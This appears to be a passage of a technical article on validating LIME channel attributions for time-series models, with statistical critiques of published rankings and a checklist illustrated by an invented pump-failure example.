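Replacing all the other channels increased the error in all eight cases, by 15.8% on average, so the model clearly used them. The effects of the three smaller sets had no consistent order. The set chosen for the specific forecast length had the largest effect in four cases, the random set in three, and the set chosen for all lengths in one. iTransformer doesn't necessarily use the channels that help a simple predictor.

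In the Electricity data, ten channels accounted for about 1% and all 320 others together for 32%. The information was probably spread over many channels or duplicated among them, and replacing one channel at a time does not reveal this. When the researchers measured the error only at the last forecast step, replacing a single channel raised it by 0.029% on average, while replacing all the others together raised it by 53%.

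Choi and colleagues also measured how much the order of the channels depends on which donor windows fill them. They split the 16 donors they averaged over into two halves and compared the rankings from each half. The median rank correlation was 0.94 for ETTh1, which has only six other channels. It was 0.77 for Solar and 0.61 for Electricity, where each ranking contained about 30 channels. With a random fill, the order of a few channels can therefore be reliable even when the order of many is not.

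The results also depended on which output was explained. When the researchers used only the error at the last forecast step, the correlation between the two halves fell to 0.41 for Electricity and 0.35 for Solar. For Electricity, rankings from different periods of the test data were almost uncorrelated even when the researchers used the whole forecast.

Changing the model changed the channel ranking more than changing the donors did. Choi and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other neural networks, TimesNet and TimeMixer, using the same channels, windows and donors. The median correlations between the three networks' rankings were −0.09, −0.01 and 0.10. One model's channel ranking is therefore a poor check on a LIME explanation of another model, even if both forecast the same variable from the same data.

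### Uniform noise on whole channels

No published study appears to isolate the effect of uniform noise on LIME's weights for whole channels. Solís-Martín and colleagues applied uniform noise to segments. Choi and colleagues replaced whole channels, but only with real recordings and without LIME. Suresh and colleagues, and Feng and Chaspari, put uniform noise into whole variables without comparing it with another fill. None of the experiments on fills reports how much the individual weights changed or how often a different channel ranked first.

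On the available evidence, the unit and the fill deserve the most attention. Grouping channels made the largest difference on the electrical load data, and changing the fill took LIME from the best deletion score to one of the worst on the engine data. Segment boundaries usually matter less. How much the fill matters depends heavily on the model and the data, since Papadeas and colleagues found little effect in most cases and reversals in a few.

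When whole channels are masked in a linear model, switching the fill from dataset means to uniform noise changes a channel's weight by its slope times the gap between its mean and its midrange. If that gap is large, as it is for rainfall, and the model is sensitive to the channel, its rank is likely to depend on the fill. A channel whose mean is close to its midrange keeps nearly the same weight with both fills, though its rank may still change if other channels' weights do.

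## Reading absolute weights as importance

Feng and Chaspari ranked the channels by the absolute values of their weights. They published the full table of ranks, so readers can check which conclusions the ranking supports.

### The depression study

The data were 142 recorded interviews between participants and an on-screen interviewer controlled by a hidden person. Each participant filled in the PHQ-8, an eight-question depression questionnaire, and a score of 10 or more counted as depression. Feng and Chaspari trained their models on 107 interviews, 30 of them with depressed participants, and tested on the other 35, including 12 with depressed participants.

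Their six-channel model, an LSTM that takes a vowel classifier's scores as input, had a macro F1 of 0.65, while the version with 2,304 channels scored 0.70. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the depressed and non-depressed classes. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged people who are depressed) with recall (the share of depressed people the model flags).

The six-channel model had a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.75, so it must have flagged 18 people, of whom 9 were depressed and 9 were not. It was therefore right about 23 of the 35 people, the same number as a model that always answers "not depressed", and about a third of the predictions behind the ranking are wrong.

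For each participant, Feng and Chaspari ranked the six channels by absolute weight. The table shows how often each channel took each place.

| Channel | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /a/ | 9 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 35 |
| /e/ | 2 | 5 | 7 | 14 | 3 | 4 | 35 |
| /i/ | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 35 |
| /o/ | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 34 |
| /u/ | 12 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 35 |
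| Not a vowel | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 35 |

The row for /o/ and the column for fifth place each add up to 34. Changing the 8 where they meet to a 9 restores both totals to 35, so the calculations below use 9. The paper doesn't explain how the weights for a participant's many utterances became a single ranking.

### What the ranks support

The next table and the statistics after it are calculations from the published counts. Feng and Chaspari did not report them.

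| Channel | Mean rank | Ranked in the top three | Share of speech segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| /u/ | 2.86 | 71% | 2.4% |
| /a/ | 3.06 | 63% | 30.0% |
| /i/ | 3.20 | 57% | 11.0% |
| /e/ | 3.66 | 40% | 8.8% |
| /o/ | 3.91 | 37% | 3.4% |
| Not a vowel | 4.31 | 31% | 44.3% |

If the channels were equally important, each would have a mean rank near 3.5. The Friedman test measures how far the ranks depart from that. With n participants, k channels and $R_c$ for the sum of channel c's ranks,

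$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12}{nk(k+1)}\sum_{c=1}^{k}R_c^2-3n(k+1)=15.6,\qquad W=\frac{\chi^2_F}{n(k-1)}=0.09$$

With 5 degrees of freedom, a statistic this large would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time, so the channels probably differ. But the participants' rankings barely agree. Kendall's W, the second number, is 1 if everyone has the same ranking and 0 if the mean ranks are all equal. Its value here, 0.09, corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.06 between two participants.

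Few individual differences are clear either. Under the Nemenyi test, which corrects for comparing all 15 pairs of channels, two mean ranks must be about 1.28 apart to count as different. Only /u/ and "not a vowel" are that far apart, with a gap of 1.46. The gap between /a/ and "not a vowel" falls just short, at 1.26.

All 35 rankings come from the same trained network, so the test shows at most that the pattern would extend to new speakers, not that retraining the network would reproduce it. Choi and colleagues found almost no correlation between the channel rankings of different forecasting networks, so another model could well produce a different ranking.

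### The claims about vowels

Feng and Chaspari concluded that information from non-vowel segments was less important than information from vowels. The "not a vowel" channel ranked fifth or sixth for 19 of the 35 participants, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Its mean rank was 4.31, and random ranks would produce a mean at least as far from the expected 3.5 about 0.5% of the time. On average, then, this channel had smaller absolute weights than the others, although it ranked in the top three for 11 participants.

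A channel is different from a set of segments. The LSTM receives values from all six channels even during a pause or a consonant. Masking the "not a vowel" channel replaces one of the six scores at every time step and leaves the other five in place. If those five are all low, the LSTM can probably still detect that there is no vowel. Testing the importance of non-vowel segments would require replacing all six channels at the time steps without a vowel.

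The second claim was that /a/ tended to have the largest weights, perhaps because it is the most common vowel in the data, but the ranks don't clearly separate it from /u/. /a/ has the most first and second places combined, 20 against 17 for /u/, but /u/ has more first places (12 against 9), more top-three places and a better mean rank. If each of those 21 first places were equally likely to go to either vowel, a split at least that uneven would occur about two times in three.

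The frequency of each sound explains only part of the order. The channels for /a/, /i/, /e/ and /o/ rank by frequency, most common first, but the channel for the most common class overall ranks last and the channel for /u/, the rarest, ranks first.

The uniform noise may have contributed to this. Suppose each channel were 1 during its own sound and 0 otherwise. The noise would average 0.5 in every channel, as if each sound occurred half the time. That is close to the normal average for "not a vowel", 0.44, but about 20 times the normal average for /u/, 0.02. If the model were linear with the same slope for every channel, the absolute weights would be proportional to the gaps between the noise average and the normal averages, which are 0.06 for "not a vowel" and 0.48 for /u/. The least common sound would rank first and the most common last, even though the model used all six channels equally.

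This explanation is also incomplete, because it would put /a/ fifth. The real channels contain scores of any size instead of zeros and ones, so the actual gaps may be quite different. Repeating the analysis with masked channels filled from other interviews would show whether /u/ still ranks first.

Feng and Chaspari (2024) later broadened the claim, writing in *Robust and Explainable Depression Identification from Speech Using Vowel-Based Ensemble Learning Approaches* that the earlier analysis "indicated the importance of spectrotemporal patterns modeled at the vowel-level". Ranks can't establish importance, because some channel comes first even when all six hardly matter. Since five of the six channels are vowels, a vowel would come first by chance for about 29 of the 35 participants, compared with 32 in the study.

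### What the absolute value removes and adds

Taking the absolute value removes the direction of the effect. In the 12 cases where /u/ ranked first, the channel could have raised the predicted likelihood of depression every time, or raised it in six and lowered it in the other six. A clinician would want to know which, even though the sign only shows the effect of the recording relative to the fill.

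Ranking also removes the sizes of the weights. Weights of 0.50, 0.02 and 0.01 produce the same ranks as 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29. One channel dominates in the first set, but the three weights in the second are almost equal, so their order may come from sampling noise.

The absolute value also adds something, because it turns noise into apparent importance. If the model ignores a channel, the estimated weight is sometimes slightly positive and sometimes slightly negative, and averages zero over many runs. Its absolute value is never negative, so its average is above zero. If the estimate $\hat w$ is normally distributed around the true weight w, then

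$$\mathbb E|\hat w|=\mathrm{SE}\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-w^2/(2\,\mathrm{SE}^2)}+|w|\left(1-2\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{|w|}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)\right)$$

SE is the standard error of the weight, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table expresses everything in standard errors.

| True size of the weight | Average absolute estimate | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
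| 1 | 1.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

If the weights have a standard error of 0.01, a channel the model doesn't use has an average absolute weight of 0.008. If the model uses none of the six channels, the largest absolute weight still averages about 0.017, and the channel with that weight ranks first.

The excess is negligible for weights more than about two standard errors from zero. With balanced masks, all channels have about the same standard error, so the excess doesn't favour one channel over another. It does, however, make weak channels look more alike than they are. The simplest precaution is to average the signed weights from repeated runs on the same window and then take the absolute value.

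Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) developed a test for whether a ranking is more than sampling noise in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*. The test first checks whether the top feature is really more important than all the others, then whether the second is more important than all those below it, and so on until a check fails. The ranks confirmed before the failure are all correct with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

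When all the standard errors are equal, each check reduces to an ordinary two-sided test against the next feature down. Suppose four channels have weights of 0.20, 0.16, 0.15 and 0.05, each with a standard error of 0.01. The first two differ by 0.04, with a standard error of 0.014, so p is about 0.005 and the first channel's lead is statistically significant. The second and third differ by only 0.01, with p about 0.48. An accurate report would rank the first channel on top and call the next two tied.

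Goldwasser and Hooker allow absolute values in this test, but they assume that the scores are normally distributed and unbiased. Absolute weights close to zero don't meet either assumption, so the test is safest for channels whose weights are far from zero. They also warn against drawing more samples until the ranking becomes significant, because repeated checking raises the chance of a false result. They provide a sequential version of the test for users who want to sample this way.

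### Averaging over many windows

People often combine the explanations of many windows to describe the model as a whole. The choice between signed and absolute weights can then reverse the conclusion. If a channel's weight is +0.30 in half the windows and −0.30 in the other half, its mean weight is zero and its mean absolute weight is 0.30. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) similarly warns that averaging the outputs of several explanation methods can give a feature a score of zero even when every method gives it a nonzero score.

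The mean absolute weight measures how far replacing the channel typically moves the output. The signed mean shows whether the channel pushes the output consistently in one direction. Both are computed from the same weights, so reporting them together takes little extra work.

Averaging absolute weights over windows doesn't remove the noise, however. With a standard error of 0.01, the signed average of an ignored channel over 35 windows is typically within 0.002 of zero, while the average of its absolute weights stays at about 0.008 however many windows there are. Squares are easier to correct:

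$$\mathbb E[\hat w^2]=w^2+\mathrm{SE}^2$$

Subtracting the squared standard error from each squared weight before averaging removes the excess.

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, found the same difference between squares and absolute values while working on a harder problem. They wanted confidence intervals for average SHAP values when the function behind the data is unknown. They could correct the mean squared value with fairly standard methods. The absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, so they had to replace it with a smooth curve that became sharper as the amount of data grew.

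A large mean absolute weight can also come from the fill alone. For example, a sensor may read close to 2 in every window, but have an observed range of 0–100 because of one faulty reading. If the fill is the midpoint, 50, the sensor's weight in a linear model is always about −48 times the slope. Its mean absolute weight is large, yet the channel does nothing to distinguish one prediction from another. This can be detected from the standard deviation of the signed weights, which is close to zero.

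*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) compared several such summaries of SHAP values. One model predicted whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people, while weekly working hours had a mean absolute value of 0.43 and were in the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range (the largest signed value minus the smallest) because of a few extreme cases.

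Okeson and colleagues also showed the different rankings to seven machine-learning developers, who became less sure that they understood the model. The researchers regarded this as an improvement, because the single ranking had made the developers overconfident. For channel weights, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the signed values is useful alongside the mean absolute weight, because it is robust to outliers and unaffected by any constant offset from the fill.

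The original LIME paper summarises a feature's overall importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute weights across explanations. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, tested this summary on two text classifiers. They removed words from each document in order of overall importance and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability. Using LIME's summary to order the words worked only slightly better than removing them at random, and the first words removed had no more effect than random ones. Dividing each word's total by the number of texts it appeared in worked better.

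Summing absolute weights favours words like "the" that appear in almost every text. Channels probably don't have this problem, because every channel is present in every window. The sum, its square root and the average therefore all rank channels in the same order.

They also point out that the size of a weight depends partly on the prediction it explains, so windows with large weights can dominate the average. *NormLime* (2019) averages a feature's absolute weights, weighting each one by the feature's relative importance in that explanation. This gives more influence to explanations in which the feature stands out, so it can hide that the feature is usually unimportant.

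Van der Linden and colleagues found that averaging over all classes can make a feature that matters for one class look unimportant. Averaging the channel weights separately for each class avoids this.

### Counting the largest coefficients

Another way to combine explanations is to keep only the largest coefficients from each and count how often each unit appears. Weiss, Sawczuk and colleagues (2025), in *High-gamma and beta bursts in the left supramarginal gyrus*, did this with recordings from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients, who saw lists of words and later said aloud the ones they remembered. One of the study's networks classified three-second recordings by whether the patient was seeing a word or recalling words.

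For the patient with the best results, Weiss and colleagues explained every test recording with LIME. Each unit was a time segment of one signal, and each electrode had two signals. In each recording, they kept the 20% of segments with the largest coefficients. The program they adapted, *lime_explanation.py*, sorts segments by absolute coefficient. They then counted how often each segment was kept, but drew no definite conclusions from the counts.

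A cutoff of 20% always selects 20% of the segments, even if every coefficient is noise. With pure noise, each segment would appear in about 20% of the recordings, typically varying by about four percentage points over 100 recordings. A flat map can therefore mean that the model uses all segments about equally, that it uses different ones each time, or that the explanations are mostly noise. Feng and Chaspari's full table of ranks keeps more information, but it also omits the sizes of the coefficients.

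Weiss and colleagues nevertheless used the flat result as evidence in their discussion. Because patients talked only during recall, they were concerned that the network might be detecting speech or preparation for speech. They argued against this because the LIME results showed no interval to be the most important.

The argument is weak because the recall recordings were cut at random from a 30-second period, so a patient might be speaking at any point in them. A network that detected speech would rely on a different segment in each recording, and the counts for the recall recordings would look flat.

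### Which comparisons hold

Comparing two channels in the same window is the safest use of channel weights. Both weights come from the same masks, fill rule and model output, and the standard errors show whether the difference is larger than the noise. The comparison still depends on the fill, so ranking channel A above channel B means that replacing A with this fill changes the output more, on average, than replacing B.

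Other comparisons need more conditions:

| Comparison | What has to be the same | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One channel in two windows | Fill distribution, mask distribution, kernel, explained class | Probabilities close to 0 or 1 |
| One channel in two models | All of the above, plus the windows and the output scale | One model giving more extreme outputs |
| Probability and log-odds | Sizes are never comparable | The order can change if channels interact |

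When weights are compared between two windows, the noise should come from the dataset's range. If it comes from each window's own range, each patient is measured against a different baseline. Suppose risk rises by 0.01 for each additional heartbeat per minute. One patient averages 105 in a window that runs from 90 to 110, and another averages 150 in a window that runs from 145 to 165. The baselines are the midranges, 100 and 155, so the weights are +0.05 and −0.05. The absolute weights are equal, although the second patient's heart rate is 45 beats per minute higher.

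The explained class also has to stay the same across windows. Some programs explain whichever class the model predicts. With two classes, this reverses the signs of the weights in some windows, and taking absolute values hides the reversal.

Changes in probability are hard to compare between windows because probabilities, unlike log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), are compressed near 0 and 1. If replacing a channel lowers the log-odds by 1, a probability of 0.50 falls to 0.27, but a probability of 0.98 falls only to 0.95. The channel looks seven times as important in the first window, although the change in log-odds is the same in both. Log-odds are usually the better scale for comparing windows, but probabilities are better if a decision depends on the probability itself.

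Within one window, the order of the channels is less sensitive to the scale than one might expect. With all masks weighted equally and no penalty, the formula for the channel weight gives

$$w_i-w_j=\text{average of }\bigl[v(i\text{ kept},\,j\text{ replaced})-v(j\text{ kept},\,i\text{ replaced})\bigr]$$

$$w_i+w_j=\text{average of }\bigl[v(\text{both kept})-v(\text{both replaced})\bigr]$$

Each average runs over all combinations of the other channels. If the log-odds are a sum of separate channel effects and the fill is fixed, every term in an average has the same sign. Converting log-odds to probabilities changes the size of the terms but not their sign. Since $|w_i| > |w_j|$ exactly when $w_i - w_j$ and $w_i + w_j$ have the same sign, the conversion can't change the order of the channels by absolute weight.

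Single-channel ablations don't have this property. For example, suppose a window has two channels, A and B, and log-odds of 2.2, which is a probability of 0.90. Keeping A raises the log-odds by 1.0, and keeping B lowers them by 1.2.

| | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation of A | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| Ablation of B | −1.2 | −0.07 |
| Channel weight of A | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Channel weight of B | −1.2 | −0.11 |

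B matters more than A by ablation on the log-odds scale but less on the probability scale, while its channel weight is larger on both. With an LSTM, the channels usually interact and the fills are random, so the guarantee no longer holds. Fitting the regression on both scales takes no extra model calls and shows whether the order depends on the scale.

Weights need the most care when comparing models. Doubling a model's log-odds doubles every weight fitted to them but keeps each prediction on the same side of 0.50. Dividing each weight by the sum of the model's absolute weights removes this difference in scale, leaving only the proportions to compare.

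*A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) shows LIME's output for one person under four classifiers and describes LIME as model-dependent because the result changes with the model. LIME should behave this way, since it explains a model's prediction. If LIME gives the same channel different weights under two models, both weights can be correct.

### Important to the model or important in the world

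A large weight means that the model's output depends on the channel. It doesn't show whether the channel is related to depression, because LIME uses the model and the recording but not the diagnosis. LIME therefore produces weights for the 12 wrong predictions in the depression study in the same way as for the 23 correct ones.

Whitehouse and colleagues distinguish between using SHAP values to describe a fitted model and using them to describe the true relationship between the inputs and the outcome, which researchers have to estimate from data. The two descriptions agree only as far as the model matches that relationship. A channel ranking for a model that was right no more often than always giving the same answer is weak evidence about how depression affects speech.

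Channel names can also mislead. At the basic setting, only 26% of the segments that the vowel classifier labelled /u/ were really /u/, compared with 73% for /a/. The LSTM may have responded to other sounds that scored highly on /u/, so it is safer to conclude that the /u/ channel mattered than that the vowel itself did.

A model can also rely on a channel because it carries information about something else. In *A Knowledge-Driven Vowel-Based Approach of Depression Classification from Speech Using Data Augmentation*, Feng and Chaspari (2022) trained a different network on the same interviews and compared its output with simple properties of the voice. For groups of ten utterances, the predicted likelihood of depression correlated with average pitch (0.40) and loudness (−0.32). They note that these two properties don't always go with depression but are strongly related to gender. In their data,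 16 of 45 women were depressed, compared with 14 of 63 men, so a model could gain some accuracy just by recognising women's voices.

They suspected that the network had learned this and called for a closer analysis. The earlier LSTM could have taken the same shortcut, because it learned from the same interviews. If the /u/ channel revealed the speaker's gender, it could get a large absolute weight for that reason, and that weight would look the same as one that reflected a real sign of depression.

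## Checking an explanation before relying on it

A channel can get a large weight because the model relies on it, or because the fill is strange, there were too few samples or the code has a bug. You can't tell which from the weight alone. The nine checks below can find most of these problems. They are ordered roughly by how much work they take, from the first, which needs no further model calls, to the last, which needs a new model.

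No single check is enough. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes earlier work in which the explanation method that ranked first on one quality measure often ranked last on another.

The example throughout is an invented report. A network uses six sensors to predict whether a pump will fail within a day, and it returns a probability of 0.79 for one window of 200 time steps. To explain this prediction, an engineer fills masked channels with uniform noise from the dataset's range, drawn afresh at every step. The program runs all 64 masks, with 15 fills for each mask that hides at least one channel, which takes 946 model calls in total. It then fits the surrogate with equal sample weights and no penalty.

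| Channel | Vibration | Pressure | Flow | Temperature | Valve position | Motor current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The engineer's report lists vibration, pressure and flow as the channels behind the prediction. Vibration and pressure pass the checks, but flow doesn't.

### Surrogate fit and effective sample size

A low R² can come from interactions between channels or from the random fills. Averaging the scores for each mask and refitting the surrogate separates these two causes. In the pump example, R² is 0.79 for the individual scores and 0.97 for the averages, so most of the scatter comes from the fills. If R² had stayed low after averaging, the engineer could have added products of mask entries to the regression or reported the effects of replacing channels together.

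R² is misleadingly high when there are few samples. If the scores are pure noise, an unpenalized regression with p weights and n samples has an average R² of p/(n − 1). That is 0.76 for 45 weights and 60 samples, 0.15 for 45 weights and 300 samples, and under 0.01 for the pump.

Unequal sample weights reduce the number of samples that really count. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

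$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i \pi_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i^2}$$

Suppose LIME draws 1,000 masks, each keeping or hiding each of six channels by coin flip. With LIME's default kernel for text, the effective sample size after weighting is about 770. With the very narrow kernel that Tan and colleagues studied, it is about 16, and those samples are all copies of the original window. A wider kernel or equal weights would fix this.

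CHAP, the disease-forecasting platform, prints R², the effective sample size and the number of weights on one line. By default it uses 300 altered samples, typically for 40 to 50 weights. For slow models, DHIS2 suggests reducing this to 100–150 samples or using an adaptive mode that picks the most informative ones. The example command on the same page uses only 30 samples to save time, which is fewer than the number of weights and too few for a real explanation.

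The log also includes CHAP's counts of negative and non-finite predictions, which should both be low. The warning about negative values refers to a logarithm, so the surrogate apparently predicts log(1 + cases). A coefficient of 0.10 would then mean roughly 10% more cases, not a tenth of a case.

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021) proposed LEAF, a set of measures for explanations like LIME's, in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*. They designed it for tabular data, and not all of it applies to channel masks.

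| LEAF measure | Definition | Use with channel masks |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | Number K of nonzero weights in the explanation | The number of channels reported |
| Local fidelity | F1 score of the surrogate's classes against the model's, on altered samples | Possible, but R² keeps more information |
| Local concordance | 1 minus the gap between surrogate and model on the original input, but at least 0 | Works unchanged |
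| Reiteration similarity | Average overlap between the features kept in two runs (features in both, divided by features in either) | Apply it to the top K channels |
| Prescriptivity | How close the model's output is to 0.5 at a point where the surrogate returns 0.5 | None, because a mask entry of 0.4 has no meaning |

Local concordance is the most useful addition to R². In one example, a random forest gave a person a probability of 0.72, and LIME's surrogate, using four of the ten features, had an average concordance of 0.78. The surrogate was off by an average of 0.22 on the prediction it was explaining, enough to reach the boundary between the classes. The pump's surrogate returns 0.77 for the original window instead of the model's 0.79, a concordance of 0.98.

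None of these numbers can reveal a bad fill. The surrogate may fit the scores perfectly even if every altered window is absurd.

### A channel the model can't use

The next check measures how large a weight can get by chance. The user adds a seventh entry to every mask, sets it to 0 or 1 at random, and doesn't connect it to any channel. Its true weight is zero, so any weight the regression gives it is noise. The user can repeat this with 100 different random entries without calling the model again, because the model has already returned all the scores.

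For the pump, 95 of the 100 useless entries have absolute weights below 0.013. The engineer is looking at six channels at once, so a fairer threshold is about 0.017, which the largest of six useless entries rarely exceeds. The weights for vibration, pressure and flow are far above this threshold, temperature's is barely above it, and those for valve position and motor current are below it. The report should describe these last two weights as indistinguishable from zero, or the engineer should draw more fills.

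A more thorough version adds a real seventh column to the window and wraps the model in a function that deletes the column before the model runs. This needs a new run, but it also tests the masking code and any distance measured between windows. If the program draws the number of replaced channels first, that draw has to include the extra channel so that it gets the same small bias as any other channel the model ignores.

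In *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods*, Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024) added two uninformative channels to an artificial dataset with six channels, trained classifiers on all eight and averaged the explanations over time steps and series. Every method except Kernel SHAP gave the two added channels the lowest scores. Kernel SHAP is the method closest to LIME, so its failure is relevant to LIME, but it probably used too few model calls for series of 4,000 values each. When the researchers masked longer segments, its scores for locating the pattern rose from chance level to several times chance.

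Their test is stricter in one way, because the classifiers received the extra channels and could have learned to use them. A nonzero weight on an extra channel could therefore be correct, while a nonzero weight on the disconnected entry is always wrong.

### New seeds

Rerunning the program with new random seeds shows whether the explanation is repeatable. DHIS2 recommends trying two or three seeds and checking whether the top features and the signs of their coefficients stay the same. CHAP's seed fixes only the altered inputs. If the forecasting model is random, two runs with the same seed can still differ, so it helps to first call the model several times on the unaltered window to see whether its forecasts vary.

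Visani and colleagues proposed two stability indices, both from 0 to 100%:

- The Variables Stability Index (VSI) takes every pair of runs and calculates the share of selected features that the two have in common. It is the average over all pairs.
- The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) puts a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient in each run. For each feature, it counts the pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, then averages over the features.

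If one run selects channels 1, 2 and 3 and another selects 1, 2 and 4, the VSI is 67% because the runs share two of their three channels. LEAF's reiteration similarity is 0.50 because they share two of the four channels that appear in at least one list. If the surrogate keeps all six channels, the lists are always identical, so both measures are useful only when applied to the top two or three.

The CSI is lenient. When two runs have equal standard errors, their intervals fail to overlap only if the coefficients differ by more than 3.9 standard errors, which happens by chance in about one pair in 180. Using fewer samples makes the intervals wider, so a very imprecise explanation can still score close to 100%. A low CSI mostly means that the formula for the intervals understates the real variation between runs. The standard deviation of each weight across runs is easier to interpret. (Anyone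 programming the index should also know that the paper's formula for overlap has a union sign where it needs an intersection.)

Visani and colleagues ran LIME ten times on one loan applicant, keeping seven of the 20 features in each explanation. With a poorly chosen kernel width and ridge penalty, every run gave a different explanation. Amparore and colleagues used 50 runs per input and found that explanations of neural networks and support vector machines varied the most. Explanations varied about as much for correct predictions as for incorrect ones, so a stable explanation does not indicate that the prediction is correct.

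In ten runs of the pump explanation, the weight for vibration stays between 0.29 and 0.31, pressure between 0.17 and 0.19, and flow between 0.16 and 0.18. The same three channels rank highest in every run, so the VSI is 100%. Pressure ranks above flow in nine of the ten runs. If the top channels had changed, the engineer would have needed more samples or a wider kernel.

Flow passes this check easily, because a bad fill gives the same wrong answer on every run.

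### Single-channel ablation

The ten runs already include 150 scores for each mask that replaces only one channel, so the single-channel ablations require no further model evaluations. Their values are 0.34 for vibration, 0.22 for pressure and 0.17 for flow, each with a standard error of about 0.01.

Flow's ablation equals its weight. The other two are 0.04 above theirs, which points to an interaction. To find the partner, replace two channels together and compare:

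$$\text{interaction}_{ij}=\text{ablation}_i+\text{ablation}_j-\text{fall when both are replaced}$$

Replacing vibration and pressure together lowers the score by 0.48, so their interaction is 0.34 + 0.22 − 0.48 = 0.08. The model responds more to the two together than to either alone. The interaction is worth mentioning in the report, but it doesn't change the conclusion that both channels matter.

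A reasonable rule is to stop relying on a single weight when the ablation result has the opposite sign, or is less than half or more than twice the size of the weight. The report should then give both numbers and name the channels that interact. This check can miss interactions that cancel each other out, and it can't detect a problem with the fill, because both numbers are computed with the same fill.

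### A second fill

Next, the engineer repeats the explanation with channels taken from other recordings of the same pump.

| Channel | Weight, uniform noise | Ablation, uniform noise | Weight, real channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Pressure | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Temperature | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The flow sensor normally reads between 40 and 60 litres per minute, but it once recorded 400 by mistake, so the noise averages about 200. Flow's original weight therefore shows how the model responds to flows that this pump can't produce. When the engineer limits the noise to the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles, the weight falls to almost nothing (0.02).

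If there is no obvious fault like the one in the flow data, both weights may be correct for their own baselines. The report should then give both weights and explain which baseline the window was compared with for each. The two fills also have to be different. In standardised data, zeros and dataset means are the same fill.

A realistic second fill can also expose a model built to deceive. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves that two models can behave identically on all real data and still get different explanations if the fill produces unrealistic inputs. The developer of an unfair model can exploit this by making its predictions look fair on unrealistic inputs. This is harder to do when the altered windows resemble real ones.

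The fill is also one of the first things to compare when LIME and another method disagree. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same units, then comparing their fills, and finally measuring each method's sampling error against a run with more samples. The methods really disagree only if all of these match.

### A deletion test with a fill the explanation didn't use

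The engineer fills the masked channels with the dataset mean, which neither earlier run used, so that the test isn't circular. The test needs only ten more model calls because each mask has one possible fill.

| Channels replaced | Score, highest-ranked first | Score, lowest-ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
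| 5 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

The average gap between the two columns after the first row is 0.35, and the best possible order would get 0.36. By that measure the ranking is almost perfect, even though flow shouldn't be third. The individual steps are more informative, because they show that replacing flow after vibration and pressure lowers the score by only 0.01.

CHAP offers a similar test as an option. It sorts features by absolute coefficient, replaces the top 10%, then the top 20% and so on, and records how far the forecast moves each time. It does the same from the bottom of the list and subtracts the area under the second curve from the area under the first. DHIS2 treats a strongly positive result as a sign of a faithful explanation. If the result is near zero or negative, DHIS2 advises trying another fill or fewer, longer segments. The documentation doesn't specify which fill the test uses,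 so users should check whether it matches the one used for the explanation.

Testing with one kind of replacement value isn't enough to choose between explanations. Serramazza and colleagues explained ConvTran, a transformer, on recordings of the Military Press exercise and tested each explanation method by replacing values with three kinds of normally distributed noise. A higher score means that replacing the top-ranked values reduced the model's performance more.

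| Test fill | Feature ablation | Feature permutation | SHAP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.776 | 0.653 | 0.871 | 0.522 |
| Matched to each channel and time step | 0.608 | 0.654 | 0.549 | 0.289 |
| Matched to the dataset as a whole | 0.699 | 0.633 | 0.674 | 0.565 |

A different explanation method scores best with each fill. On their artificial data, the first fill made all four classifiers predict the same class for every series, and random rankings scored about as well as real ones. To address this, they test with up to six fills, discard those where the explanation isn't at least 15% better than a random ranking, and average the rest. This removes fills that break the model, but it can also remove valid tests that the explanation failed. For a single explanation, reporting the result for every fill is better.

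### Randomising the model's parameters

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when random values replace the model's trained parameters. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test, which compares the explanations before and after the replacement. The user can randomize all layers at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or one layer at a time while the others keep their trained values. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) applied the cumulative version to time-series networks, starting at the output, and scored explanation methods by how similar their maps remained. Its similarity measure comes from image analysis, but for six channel weights, comparing the numbers directly is enough.

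LIME should pass almost automatically because it uses only the model's outputs. Lin and colleagues prove that if the outputs of two models never differ by more than δ, then

$$\lVert w-w'\rVert_2\le 2\sqrt{C}\,\delta$$

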